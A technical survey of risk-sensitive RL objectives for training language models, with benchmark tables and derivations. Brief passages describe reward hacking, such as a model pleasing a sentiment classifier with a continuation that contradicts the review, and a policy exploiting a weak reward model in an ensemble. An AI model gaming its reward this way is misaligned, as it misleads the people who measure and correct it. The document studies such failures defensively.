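| Dr. GRPO | +0.88 | −0.88 |
| GRPO | +2.65 | −2.65 |
| Entropic, β = 2 | +1.55 | −0.42 |
| Entropic, β = −2 | +0.42 | −1.55 |

GRPO gives a rare success and a rare failure equal weight. With $\beta=2$, a rare success gets nearly four times the weight of a rare failure, and with $\beta=-2$ the reverse is true. Jiang and colleagues trained only with $\beta$ at or above zero.

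Jiang and colleagues first tested the idea on a toy problem with 100 possible actions. The best action earned 1.0, but the policy started out concentrated on another that earned 0.6. Training found the best action when $\beta$ was at least 4, and otherwise settled on the one that earned 0.6. It can settle there because ordinary training can make the best action less likely while a more common action still beats the average. They prove that a large enough $\beta$ always makes the best action more likely, but that increasing $\beta$ too far slows learning.

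The successful policies learned to choose the best action consistently, so risk-seeking training need not produce an erratic policy. A policy that always earns the highest reward maximises both the entropic objective and the average reward. Takakura and colleagues also point out that the risk-seeking objective is concave in the policy, a property that their convergence proof requires and that risk-averse objectives lack.

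Jiang and colleagues then trained five language models on mathematics problems and tested them on MATH500 and five sets of competition problems. The table gives average pass@1 and pass@32, in percent, for three of the models.

| Model and training set | Before training | GRPO | RS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DeepMath | 6.7 / 30.5 | 21.4 / 37.5 | 21.3 / 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DeepMath | 4.9 / 28.7 | 26.6 / 45.3 | 28.6 / 48.3 |
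| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | 4.9 / 28.7 | 24.5 / 40.0 | 26.4 / 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 4.9 / 28.7 | 23.7 / 41.8 | 24.8 / 43.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, MATH | 14.8 / 38.4 | 27.7 / 48.1 | 30.3 / 53.1 |

RS-GRPO raised pass@32 in every row, by 1.6 to 5 points, and pass@1 stayed level or improved. The other two models were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. GRPO reduced Llama's pass@32 on MATH500 from 89.6% to 78.4%, and RS-GRPO recovered about half the loss, reaching 83.8%. With several hundred attempts per problem, neither model did better after RS-GRPO than before any training.

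The gains in pass@32 came with some loss of reliability. For the 7B model trained on DeepMath, 8% of the problems it never solved after GRPO became occasionally solvable with RS-GRPO, while 3% moved the other way. But of the problems it always solved after GRPO, 3% were solved only some of the time with RS-GRPO, while 1% moved the other way.

### RiskPO and the worst scores

Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *RiskPO*, appear to take the opposite approach. They describe their method as risk-averse, but also want it to encourage exploration. RiskPO groups questions into bundles, usually of five, and scores each bundle by the number of correct answers. It gives extra weight to the lowest 20% of bundle scores and normal weight to those between the 20th and 80th percentiles, and it leaves the top 20% out of the objective.

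Suppose the 20th percentile is a score of 2, the 80th percentile is 4, and the lowest scores get double weight. The first two correct answers are then worth 2 units each, the third and fourth are worth 1 each, and the fifth is worth nothing.

In the paper's tests, RiskPO started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and averaged 46.7% on six hard mathematics benchmarks with one attempt per problem. DAPO, a refined version of GRPO, averaged 43.9%, GRPO 40.4% and Dr. GRPO 40.0%. Part of the lead comes from two 30-problem competition sets, where RiskPO solved 10 problems in each and DAPO solved 9 and 8. The lead was smaller on easier problems. RiskPO scored 56.2% on the MATH benchmark against DAPO's 55.2%, and the two tied at 80.3% on GSM8K. RiskPO's lead over GRPO also grew when the models had 16 attempts per problem instead of one.

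These results are weak evidence for risk aversion, because the pooled bundle score can't separate risk from average accuracy. If the questions in a bundle are drawn at random, each answer passes with probability $\bar p$, the model's average accuracy, and the bundle score follows a binomial distribution that depends only on $\bar p$. Any measure of that distribution that rises with $\bar p$ has the same best policies as ordinary training. Its gradient also points in the same direction, so on average a hard question gets no more weight than an easy one.

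The gains may therefore come from side effects of the method, such as how noisy its updates are or how it limits their size. Bundling seems important, because without it the average over MATH and GSM8K fell from 68.3% to 65.8%, slightly below GRPO's 66.6%. Ren and colleagues also tried a risk-seeking version that emphasised the highest bundle scores. It reached only about 54% on MATH, and its answers lost variety much faster. They take this as support for risk aversion, but the binomial argument applies to that version too. The argument doesn't explain their finding that RiskPO scored better than GRPO in the lower tail of the training data at nearly the same average reward.

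### Do the methods lie on one range?

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CurveRL*, claim that REINFORCE, GRPO and MaxRL are different points on a continuum of risk preference. MaxRL maximises the average logarithm of the success rate, which makes the weight on a prompt $1/p$. The continuum they have in mind is the entropic objective, which for pass/fail rewards gives a prompt the weight

$$w_\beta(p)=\frac{e^\beta-1}{\beta\,\big(1+p\,(e^\beta-1)\big)}.$$

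As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight approaches 1, as in REINFORCE. As $\beta$ grows, the weight becomes proportional to $1/p$, as in MaxRL. Sun and colleagues prove both limits, so the claim holds for these two methods.

No value of $\beta$ makes the entropic objective reproduce GRPO's weighting. As the success rate rises, the entropic weight falls for any positive $\beta$ and increases for any negative $\beta$, but GRPO's weight falls until the success rate reaches 50% and then increases. The table includes two other objectives for comparison. Only the pattern within each row matters, because multiplying a whole row by a constant just changes the step size.

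| Objective | Weight at p = 5% | p = 50% | p = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-variance, λ = 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.9 |
| REINFORCE, Dr. GRPO | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Entropic, β = 2 | 2.4 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| MaxRL | 20 | 2 | 1.05 |
| pass@8 | 5.6 | 0.06 | almost 0 |
| GRPO | 4.6 | 2 | 4.6 |

Except for GRPO's, the rows are ordered from risk-averse at the top to risk-seeking at the bottom. GRPO resembles a risk-seeking method on prompts the model usually fails and a risk-averse one on prompts it usually passes.

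The same emphasis on hard prompts can be called risk-averse or risk-seeking, depending on which spread one means. For pass/fail rewards, the law of total variance gives

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[p_x(1-p_x)\big]+\mathrm{Var}_x(p_x)=\bar p\,(1-\bar p),$$

where $p_x$ is the success rate on prompt $x$. If average accuracy stays the same, reducing the differences between prompts must increase the spread within prompts by the same amount. A method that favours hard prompts therefore avoids risk between prompts and seeks it within them.

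Sun and colleagues' CurveRL also emphasises hard prompts, but it judges difficulty by comparing a prompt's success rate with those of other recent prompts. It gives extra weight to prompts with relatively low success rates and to prompts whose success rates are common at that stage of training. On five mathematics benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with CurveRL averaged 26.7% on pass@1 and 53.4% on pass@64, compared with 26.4% and 48.7% with MaxRL and 25.1% and 43.7% with GRPO. As with RS-GRPO, most of the improvement appeared when the model was allowed many attempts.

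### When spread helps and when it harms

Spread is useful when a checker can pick the best of many attempts. It can also help during training, when successes are rare and the model needs to learn as much as possible from each one. This benefit is limited because risk-seeking training can give a correct answer more weight only if the group contains one. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 16 attempts contains a correct answer only about 15% of the time.

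Sampling many answers can help even without a checker, if the most common answer is usually right. Sun and colleagues took the most common of 2,048 answers to each MATH-500 problem from a 1.7-billion-parameter model. That answer was correct on 78.8% of problems when the model was trained with CurveRL and 77.2% with MaxRL, although CurveRL was slightly less accurate on single attempts (71.6% against 72.1%).

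Spread within prompts offers no such benefit when a user gets only one answer, and training for many attempts can make that answer worse. In *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model to maximise pass@8 and tested it on 500 new problems. Over five runs, average pass@8 rose from 83.8% to 85.5%, but pass@1 fell from 70.1% to 67.7%.

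Training for success in eight attempts can conflict with success on one attempt because all prompts share the same model parameters, so an update that helps with one problem can make the model worse at another. On any single prompt the two goals agree, since a higher chance of success on one attempt always means a higher chance in eight. Training for pass@k gives each prompt the weight $k(1-p)^{k-1}$, where $p$ is the model's chance of solving it in one attempt. With eight attempts, this is about 3.8 for a prompt that the model solves 10% of the time and less than one millionth for a prompt that it solves 90% of the time. If learning the hard prompts worsens performance on the easy ones, the objective barely penalizes the loss.

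Barakat and colleagues measured this conflict by comparing the direction that would most improve pass@1 with the one that would most improve pass@8. The two directions were almost unrelated at the start of training. By the end, they were partly opposed, with a cosine similarity of −0.25.

The entropic objective is less extreme. At $\beta=2$, a prompt the model almost always solves still gets about one seventh the weight of a prompt it almost never solves. This may explain why RS-GRPO largely maintained pass@1. Jiang and colleagues compared RS-GRPO with two methods that train directly for pass@k, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B and DeepMath. Those methods had higher pass@32 (51.0% and 49.8%, against 48.3% for RS-GRPO) but lower pass@1 (26.2% and 26.3%, against 28.6%).

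## Does training against the worst outputs make them rarer?

In experiments on small language models, training on the lowest-scoring outputs raised scores in the lower tail, but mostly for failures common enough to appear in every batch. Designers who worry about toxic or dangerous output want training to give most weight to a model's worst answers, because a model that behaves well on average can still cause serious harm once in a thousand answers. Training for pass@k instead gives most weight to the best answers.

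### Why an average misses rare harm

Suppose a model earns 1 for an ordinary answer and −10 for a harmful one, and one answer in 1,000 is harmful. Its mean reward is 0.989. Halving the number of harmful answers raises the mean by only 0.0055, while making every ordinary answer 1% better raises it by about 0.01. If both changes are equally easy to learn, training on the average favours improving the ordinary answers. Liu and colleagues point out in their work on risk-conditioned fine-tuning that a limit on average harm has a similar weakness, because very safe answers can offset harmful ones.

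The standard deviation responds more strongly, falling from 0.35 to 0.25 when the number of harmful answers halves. But it also rises when a few answers are unusually good, and it can be lower for a model that occasionally gives harmful answers than for one that is merely uneven, such as the model in this table that earns 0.5 half the time and 1.5 the other half.

| Measure | Model with rare disasters | Uneven model |
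|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.99 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| Mean-std, λ = 1 | 0.64 | 0.5 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.5 |
| CVaR, α = 0.01 | −0.1 | 0.5 |

CVaR, the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes, reverses the mean-std objective's ranking of the two models at α = 0.01 but agrees with it at α = 0.1, where ordinary answers make up 99% of the disaster-prone model's tail. The uneven model scores higher only when α is below about 0.022, so a tail objective protects against rare harm only if α is small enough for the harm to dominate the tail. CVaR and the standard deviation always rank two models the same way when their reward distributions have the same mean and shape, for example when both are normal.

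Among real models, the mean is often a good guide to the tail. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) used three AI judges to score eleven models' answers to 901 socially sensitive prompts. It ranked the models by mean harm and by average harm on the worst 5% of prompts, and the two rankings differ only in the order of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Claude had slightly lower mean harm (0.449 against 0.463) but did worse in the tail (3.78 against 3.50). This swap may be noise, because the confidence intervals of some closely ranked models overlap. The tail here consists of difficult prompts with one answer each, so it doesn't show how often a model would give a harmful answer to the same prompt if asked repeatedly.

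### Most samples drop out

Tail objectives need many more samples than the average does. Leaving out the KL penalty, the gradient of CVaR is

$$\nabla\,\text{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{r\le t\}\,(r-t)\,s\big],$$

where $t$ is the reward that marks off the worst fraction α, $\mathbf{1}\{r\le t\}$ is 1 for responses at or below that reward and 0 for the rest, and $s$ is the direction that makes a response more likely. At α = 0.1, nine responses in ten get a weight of zero, and the formula multiplies the weight of the remaining one by ten.

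The squared multiplier, $1/\alpha^2$, applies to a fraction α of the responses, so the variance of the gradient estimate grows roughly as $1/\alpha$ if the gaps $r-t$ stay about the same size. Reducing α from 0.5 to 0.05 then takes about ten times as many responses for the same precision. Liu and colleagues prove a worst-case bound on the squared error that grows faster, as $1/\alpha^2$.

Small groups make this harder. A group of eight responses has a 43% chance of containing none from the worst tenth of the distribution. A program can treat the lowest-scoring response in each group as the tail, but that introduces a bias. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the worst fifth averages 0.1, but the lowest of five responses averages 0.167, the lowest two of ten average 0.136, and the lowest 20 of 100 average 0.104. *OrderGrad* compares group sizes on a simple problem with a known 20%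 CVaR gradient. Larger groups reduced the bias but increased the variance.

Sometimes the worst outputs provide no training signal. If a model fails a pass/fail task more than 10% of the time, every reward in the worst tenth equals the threshold (the 10th-percentile reward), so the gradient at α = 0.1 is zero. A model that starts out weak can't learn from its successes either, because their rewards are above the threshold and the objective excludes them.

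### Risk-averse RLHF

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues dealt with this problem by introducing risk aversion gradually (*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, 2025). Their method, first published in 2024, starts from a model already fine-tuned on good examples. In each round, the model answers 128 prompts once each, and the method updates the model on the answers with the lowest returns (the reward minus the KL penalty).

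For the first 30 rounds, the method uses all 128 answers. It then keeps a steadily smaller share, reaching the target α 95% of the way through training. The target was 0.4 for completing film reviews in a positive tone and 0.2 for completing Wikipedia comments without toxicity. These targets applied only to the last 10 of 194 rounds on the reviews and the last 15 of 288 on the comments. Over the whole run, training used an average of about 73% of the answers on the reviews and 62% on the comments, which is mild risk aversion.

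With one answer per prompt, the lowest returns come largely from the hardest prompts, so the method mainly targets differences in return between prompts. The evaluation also mainly targets these differences, because its tail consists of prompts that already score badly before the model adds anything, such as the opening of a hostile review.

On these prompts, GPT-2 (117 million parameters) did better after risk-averse training than after ordinary RLHF. Its average tail score over three training runs rose from 1.69 to 2.06 on the Wikipedia comments and from 2.56 to 2.83 on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of web text, with standard deviations between runs below 0.1. On film reviews the score rose from −1.16 to −0.44. This gain is less certain because the standard deviations were 0.37 and 0.51.

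Chaudhary and colleagues also give the mean over all test prompts for two experiments, with one training run per method.

| Model and task | Mean, RLHF | Mean, risk-averse | Tail, RLHF | Tail, risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters), film reviews | 1.01 | 1.24 | −1.51 | −1.11 |
| GPT-2, RealToxicityPrompts | 4.29 | 4.58 | 2.44 | 2.83 |

Both the mean and the tail improved. The tail rose by 0.40 on the reviews and 0.39 on the toxicity task. If every prompt had gained as much as the average prompt, the tail would have risen by 0.23 and 0.29, so a general shift in scores could explain most of its improvement.

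Stronger risk aversion also raised the average reward. On film reviews, lowering α from 0.4 to 0.2 increased GPT-2's mean reward from 1.57 to 1.76, whereas trading average reward for a better tail would have lowered it. Perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns lower probability to a fixed sample of good text, rose from 46.3 to 48.6. The risk-averse models may simply have moved further from the reference policy. A comparison with ordinary RLHF using a weaker KL penalty would help test this, but the baselines don't include one.

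The same classifiers supplied the training rewards and scored the final outputs, so a higher score may partly reflect the model exploiting the classifier. In one example, the prompt is a review that calls a film awful and its plot stupid, then stops mid-sentence at "The acting". The risk-averse model continued "was fantastic and I loved", and the sentiment score rose from −2.99 to 0.69. The continuation improved only the tone, and it contradicts the rest of the review.

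### A second test of the same method

Liu and colleagues tested risk-averse RLHF again in 2026, using Pythia-70M and five training runs per setting. They trained separate policies at several levels of α and measured each policy's average score over its worst 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of outcomes. Higher scores are better on every task. They did not include an ordinary RLHF policy in the comparison, so the closest substitute is the policy trained at α = 0.9.

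| Task | Policy trained at α = 0.1: worst 20% / worst 80% | Policy trained at α = 0.9: worst 20% / worst 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Safe-RLHF (avoiding harmful answers) | 8.48 / 9.14 | 5.57 / 8.74 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | −0.105 / −0.086 | −0.292 / −0.094 |
| Film reviews | 0.66 / 0.79 | 0.29 / 0.89 |

On the two safety tasks, training at α = 0.1 greatly improved the worst 20% with no apparent loss over the worst 80%. But the worst 80% leaves out the best fifth of outcomes, so it can hide a loss in the mean. On Safe-RLHF, we can work out the average score of the outcomes between the 60% and 80% marks from the published figures. For the policy trained at α = 0.9, the worst 60% averaged 7.55, so this slice averaged

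$$\frac{0.8\times 8.74-0.6\times 7.55}{0.2}\approx 12.3.$$

The same calculation gives 9.4 for the policy trained at α = 0.1. The less risk-averse policy therefore scored much better on its good outputs, and may have had a higher overall mean.

The film-review figures seem to show a gain in the tail traded for a loss of 0.10 over the worst 80%, but that loss is small beside standard deviations of about 0.25 between runs. The score on this task is also a probability, so it can't exceed 1, yet the slice calculation for the policy trained at α = 0.9 gives 1.49. The columns therefore can't all describe the same set of outputs. Sampling noise between separate evaluations may be the reason.

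Liu and colleagues also evaluated answers with a separate judge, the language model Gemma 4 31B. On Safe-RLHF, it never rated an answer from the untrained model above one from their risk-averse model. This confirms that training made answers safer by a standard other than the training score. It doesn't show that the tail objective was responsible, because they didn't give the judge any answers from a model trained with ordinary RLHF.

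Their own algorithm measures risk separately on each prompt. Instead of selecting low-scoring answers, it uses a small network to predict the threshold $t$. When they trained a separate policy for each α, this version did better than the original in most cases.

### Predicting a range of rewards

A reward model normally gives each response a single number, which can hide the fact that some people would find the response excellent and others offensive. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, trained a reward model to predict 19 quantiles of the reward instead, from the 5th percentile to the 95th. The policy then trains on

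$$U=\mathbb{E}\big[-e^{-\lambda r}\big],$$

where the average is over the predicted quantiles and a larger $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on low rewards. With $\lambda=0.5$, a response equally likely to deserve 1 or 9 gets the same utility as one that certainly deserves 2.35, although its mean reward is 5.

The predicted range describes uncertainty about one response. Training also averages $U$ over the policy's responses, so the exponential affects variation between responses too. This makes the training objective the entropic objective without its logarithm.

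The model predicts quantiles for separate qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and then takes a weighted average of the matching quantiles. This averaging can hide a conflict between qualities. If the model predicts with certainty that a response scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, equal weights give 0.5 at every quantile. The predicted reward then has no spread, so the risk-averse utility adds no penalty for the conflict.

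Dorka trained two policies from Llama 3 8B on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, one on the mean predicted reward and the other on $U$. The policy trained on $U$ finished with higher predicted rewards at the 5th to 25th percentiles and a similar mean, which is what a risk-averse objective should achieve. Dorka reports the results only as curves, and scored both policies with the same reward model used to train them. The experiment therefore shows that the policy learned to satisfy the new utility, but it doesn't establish that people would see fewer terrible answers.

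### Risk as drift from the reference model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*, added a risk term to the DPO loss. For a response $y$, the term is based on

$$D(x,y)=\sum_t \Phi_{z\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left(\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid x,y^{<t})}{\pi(z\mid x,y^{<t})}\right),$$

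where $y^{<t}$ is the text before token $t$, $z$ is a possible next token, and $\Phi$ is a risk measure such as CVaR or entropic risk. If $\Phi$ were an ordinary average, each term would be the KL divergence from the reference policy to the trained one. The measure is "nested" because it applies at every token to the value of what may follow, while risk-averse RLHF looks only at the return of the finished response.

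The quantity inside $\Phi$ compares two models' probabilities and contains no reward, so "risk" here largely means drift from the reference model. Zhang and colleagues report a better balance between alignment performance and drift on film reviews, Anthropic's conversations and AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following. Limiting drift can preserve the reference model's faults as well as its useful abilities. If the reference model occasionally gives dangerous advice, a policy that stays close to it will probably do so too.

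### Failures too rare to appear in training

Where α was reported, training runs used values of 0.1 or more, far above the one-in-a-thousand failure rates that motivate tail objectives. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives an example of an even rarer failure, in which a chat model is likely to comply with a dangerous request on one prompt in 100 million. An evaluation on a million prompts would probably miss every such prompt, while a deployment with ten billion would include about 100. Changing α does not help if the training data contain no prompts of this kind.

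One way around this is to forecast rare failures. Each evaluation prompt gets a risk score based on how close the model comes to failing, such as the probability that its response begins with an offensive word. Jones and colleagues (2025) fit a straight line to the highest scores on a suitable scale and extend it to rarer prompts. When Schwarzer and Niekum tried this on real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

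They then trained models to make the forecast more accurate. They repeatedly split the training prompts into a small evaluation set and a large mock deployment, and used the forecast error as the loss. A model could reduce this error by becoming more dangerous on the evaluation prompts, so they let each prompt affect the update only when following its gradient would lower that prompt's risk score.

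The main language-model test was a game in which a model must never reveal a password. The risk score came from the model's own probability of revealing the password, so it measured the failure directly, without a reward model. Training on the forecast error reduced the squared error on new prompts by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for training that lowered the risk scores directly. Both methods reduced the worst-case risk by about the same amount, but training on the forecast error changed the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts far less. It also improved forecasts for language models of up to 8 billion parameters.

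## What if the spread comes from disagreement among reward models?

Two reward models can give the same response different scores. The variance of those scores measures uncertainty about the response's true reward. Penalising this variance guards against reinforcing a response only because one reward model overrated it.

The law of total variance separates this doubt from within-prompt spread. Pick a response $y$ from the policy and a reward model $i$ from a collection of them (an ensemble), both at random, and write $\bar r(y)$ for the ensemble's average score. Then

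$$\mathrm{Var}[r_i(y)]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_y\big[\mathrm{Var}_i[r_i(y)]\big]}_{\text{disagreement}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_y\big[\bar r(y)\big]}_{\text{within-prompt spread}}.$$

### How much identical reward models disagree

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, compared ten reward models trained on the same data with the same settings. The models scored responses from four RewardBench test sets on a scale from 1 to 20. The figures here are from the paper's latest version, dated October 2026.

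| Test set | Median variance of the preferred response's score | Median variance of the preferred score minus the rejected score |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 3.81 | 1.38 |
| Chat-Hard | 4.53 | 0.24 |
| Safety | 5.14 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning | 4.44 | 0.01 |

A variance of 4 is a standard deviation of 2 points, which is large on this scale. The difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt varied much less across reward models. If a model's errors on the two responses were unrelated, the difference would have about twice the variance of a single score, so most of the disagreement must come from some models scoring both responses higher than other models do. GRPO removes such offsets by subtracting the group average, so the right-hand column better shows how much the disagreement matters in training.

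The ten reward models share everything except the final layer, which turns the model's internal representation into a score. Banerjee and colleagues trained one reward model based on Gemma-2B, froze it, and then trained ten different final layers on top, each with 2,048 weights. Ten models trained separately from the start might disagree more.

### Subtracting the variance

The usual way to use an ensemble cautiously is to subtract a multiple of its variance from its average score. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this penalty on language models with ensembles of $k=5$ reward models:

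$$R_\lambda(x,y)=\bar r(x,y)-\frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(r_i(x,y)-\bar r(x,y)\big)^2.$$

Suppose three reward models all score response A at 6, but score response B at 3, 6 and 12. B has the higher average, 7, but its variance is 14, so A ranks higher for any $\lambda$ above 1/14, or about 0.07.

This penalty is easier to train on than the mean-variance objective from earlier sections. The penalty for a response doesn't depend on what else the policy might write, so a program can use $R_\lambda$ in place of the reward. The main drawback is that the ensemble takes extra memory and computation (*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, 2024).

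Coste and colleagues treated a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and used it to label the training data for much smaller reward models. In some experiments, they made a quarter of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement between people. They then picked the highest-scoring of up to 12,500 answers to each prompt. With noisy labels, ensembles raised the true reward by up to about 75% compared with a single reward model. As the number of candidates grew, selecting by the plain average eventually chose worse answers, but selecting by the penalised score did not. With PPO, the disagreement penalty prevented this decline only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. Without an ensemble, the KL penalty had to be 20 times larger, which noticeably reduced performance.

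A later test had mixed results. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured how often a stronger judge preferred a model's output to a human-written one. On a summarisation task, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model won 15.7% of the time before this stage of training, 21.0% after Dr. GRPO and only 6.1% after training with the variance penalty. On general instructions, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's win rate fell from 37.8% to 26.9% with Dr. GRPO but rose slightly to 38.3% with the penalty. The ensemble had only three members, each smaller than the single reward model in the comparison, so its variance estimates were probably poor.

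Ono and colleagues propose an alternative that needs only one reward model. For each response, they calculate how far the weights of the reward model's final layer would have to move before the response's advantage changed sign. Training gives less weight to responses whose advantage changes sign easily, and reverses the weight of those whose advantage does so most easily. The Pythia model's win rate rose to 60.0%, but on summarisation with the Qwen model, the method did no better than Dr. GRPO (66.0% against 66.9%).

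### The chance of making a model worse

Banerjee and colleagues start from a different question, which is how likely training is to do harm. They define risk as the probability that the trained policy $\pi$ is no better than the reference policy under the true reward $r^*$:

$$\text{Risk}=\Pr\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r^*]\le\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r^*]\Big].$$

Risk here is the probability, over reward models, that the policy fails to improve. If we trained a new reward model many times and optimised a policy against each one, the risk would be the fraction of those policies that failed to improve. A policy whose answers vary widely can still have low risk if its average reward is reliably better than before.

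The risk calculation assumes that the vector $R$ of scores for all responses follows a multivariate normal distribution with mean $r^*$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds the variance of each response's score, and the other entries measure how errors on different responses vary together. The assumption allows any pattern of correlation, but requires the errors on each response to average to zero over many reward models.

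Training changes the policy by $d=\pi-\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the vector of changes in probability. For each prompt these changes add up to zero. The update maximises the estimated gain $R^\top d$ under a limit on the size of the change,

$$\tfrac12\,d^\top H d\le\varepsilon,$$

where the matrix $H$ determines which changes count as large. If $H$ is the identity matrix, size is ordinary squared distance. A limit on the KL divergence is approximately the same constraint with $1/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ on the diagonal of $H$. Neither choice takes account of how reliable the scores are.

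The paper's main theorem is that $H=\Sigma$ gives the lowest risk of any symmetric, positive definite $H$, provided the update is small enough that no response's probability reaches zero. With this choice, the constraint limits $d^\top\Sigma d$, the variance of the estimated gain.

### The proof by angles

The argument is easiest to follow for a single prompt. Solving the problem above gives an update proportional to $H^{-1}(R-c\mathbf{1})$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones and the number $c$ makes the changes add up to zero. Let $v$ be the direction that the same rule would choose if it could see the true rewards. Because $H$ is symmetric, $R$ and $r^*$ can swap places in the formula for the true gain:

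$$r^{*\top}d=\text{(a positive number)}\times R^\top v.$$

Training therefore fails to improve the policy exactly when $R^\top v\le0$. The direction $v$ is fixed, so $R^\top v$ is a normally distributed number with mean $r^{*\top}v$ and variance $v^\top\Sigma v$. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution,

$$\text{Risk}=\Phi\left(-\frac{r^{*\top}v}{\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma v}}\right).$$

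Now write $v_\Sigma$ for the direction that results from choosing $H=\Sigma$, which is $\Sigma^{-1}(r^*-c\mathbf{1})$ with its own value of $c$. Since the entries of $v$ add up to zero, the constant drops out and $r^{*\top}v=v_\Sigma^\top\Sigma v$. This is an inner product, so the fraction equals

$$\sqrt{v_\Sigma^\top\Sigma v_\Sigma}\;\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $v$ and $v_\Sigma$ when $\Sigma$ defines lengths and angles. The square root is the same for every $H$. The risk is lowest when the cosine is 1, which happens when $v$ points in the same direction as $v_\Sigma$, and $H=\Sigma$ guarantees this. The limit $\varepsilon$ affects only the length of the step, so it doesn't enter the formula.

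Consider three responses with true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, independent errors, and error variances of 9, 1 and 1. With ordinary squared distance, $v$ is (−1, 0, 1), the mean is 2 and the variance is 10, so the risk is about 26%. The angle to the safest direction is about 43 degrees. Choosing $H=\Sigma$ reduces the angle to zero and the risk to about 20%.

The same example shows why subtracting the variance from the reward is less dependable. The table compares the case where the uncertain response is actually the worst of the three with the case where it is the best.

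| Update | Risk if the uncertain response is worst | Risk if it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26% | 26% |
| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | 19% | 35% |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 0.1% | 97% |
| Covariance ($H=\Sigma$) | 20% | 20% |

The penalty makes responses less likely when the reward models disagree about them, whatever their scores. This works well if those responses tend to be bad, as they may be when a policy exploits a weakness in one reward model. Otherwise it pushes the policy away from good responses. The covariance update instead changes the probabilities of these responses less, whether it is raising or lowering them. The theorem compares only different choices of $H$, so the penalty can still do better, as it does in two cases in the first column.

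### Dividing by the variance

Existing training software can't easily impose a limit based on $\Sigma$, but it can use a different reward. Banerjee and colleagues therefore propose Risk-Aware Policy Optimization (RAPO), which replaces the reward with

$$S(x,y)=\frac{R(x,y)-c_x}{\sigma^2(x,y)}.$$

Here $\sigma^2(x,y)$ is the ensemble's variance for that response. The baseline $c_x$ is the prompt's average reward, weighted by $1/\sigma^2(x,y)$ so that reliable scores count for more. If a response's variance doubles and the baseline stays the same, its influence on training halves.

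This score gives the safest direction exactly when the errors on different responses are independent and the limit on the update is ordinary squared distance. A KL limit would also require dividing the score by the response's probability under the reference policy, which isn't practical for long texts. Among 16 responses to the same prompt, the probabilities typically differed by a factor of about $10^{24}$, so the least likely response would determine the whole update. RAPO leaves out this division and keeps PPO's usual KL penalty, so it only approximates the safest update. In the PPO experiments, it also uses one baseline for a whole batch of prompts, because each prompt has only one response and a per-prompt baseline would equal its reward, making every score zero.

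Using only the diagonal of $\Sigma$ loses information too. Suppose each reward model's error is an offset common to all responses to a prompt, plus a separate error for each response. With the full matrix, the offset has no effect because the changes in probability add up to zero, but with only the diagonal, it adds to every response's variance. If two responses have separate error variances of 0.5 and 2 and the offset has a variance of 4, the diagonal entries are 4.5 and 6. The second response's separate error has four times the variance of the first's, but RAPO treats the second response's variance as only a third larger, which brings its update closer to ordinary training. The large offsets among the ten reward models suggest that this could matter in practice.

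### Tests on bandits

A bandit is a decision problem with a fixed set of options, called arms, each with an unknown reward. It can represent one prompt with a fixed list of possible responses. Banerjee and colleagues first tried three arms, where the worst arm had the noisiest score, and drew 1,000 sets of scores. Training without the variances did worse than choosing at random 39% of the time, compared with 0.15% for training with them. (0.15% of 1,000 draws is 1.5, so this figure can't be a simple count.) The example illustrates the idea, but its setup favours caution about noisy scores.

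In larger bandits, the variances were random, with the largest up to 50 times the smallest. The updates were small enough for the theorem to apply.

| Method | 50 arms | 100 arms | 500 arms | 1,000 arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.163 | 0.190 | 0.180 | 0.185 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | 0.169 | 0.198 | 0.181 | 0.176 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 0.291 | 0.330 | 0.263 | 0.197 |
| Covariance | 0.055 | 0.067 | 0.051 | 0.058 |

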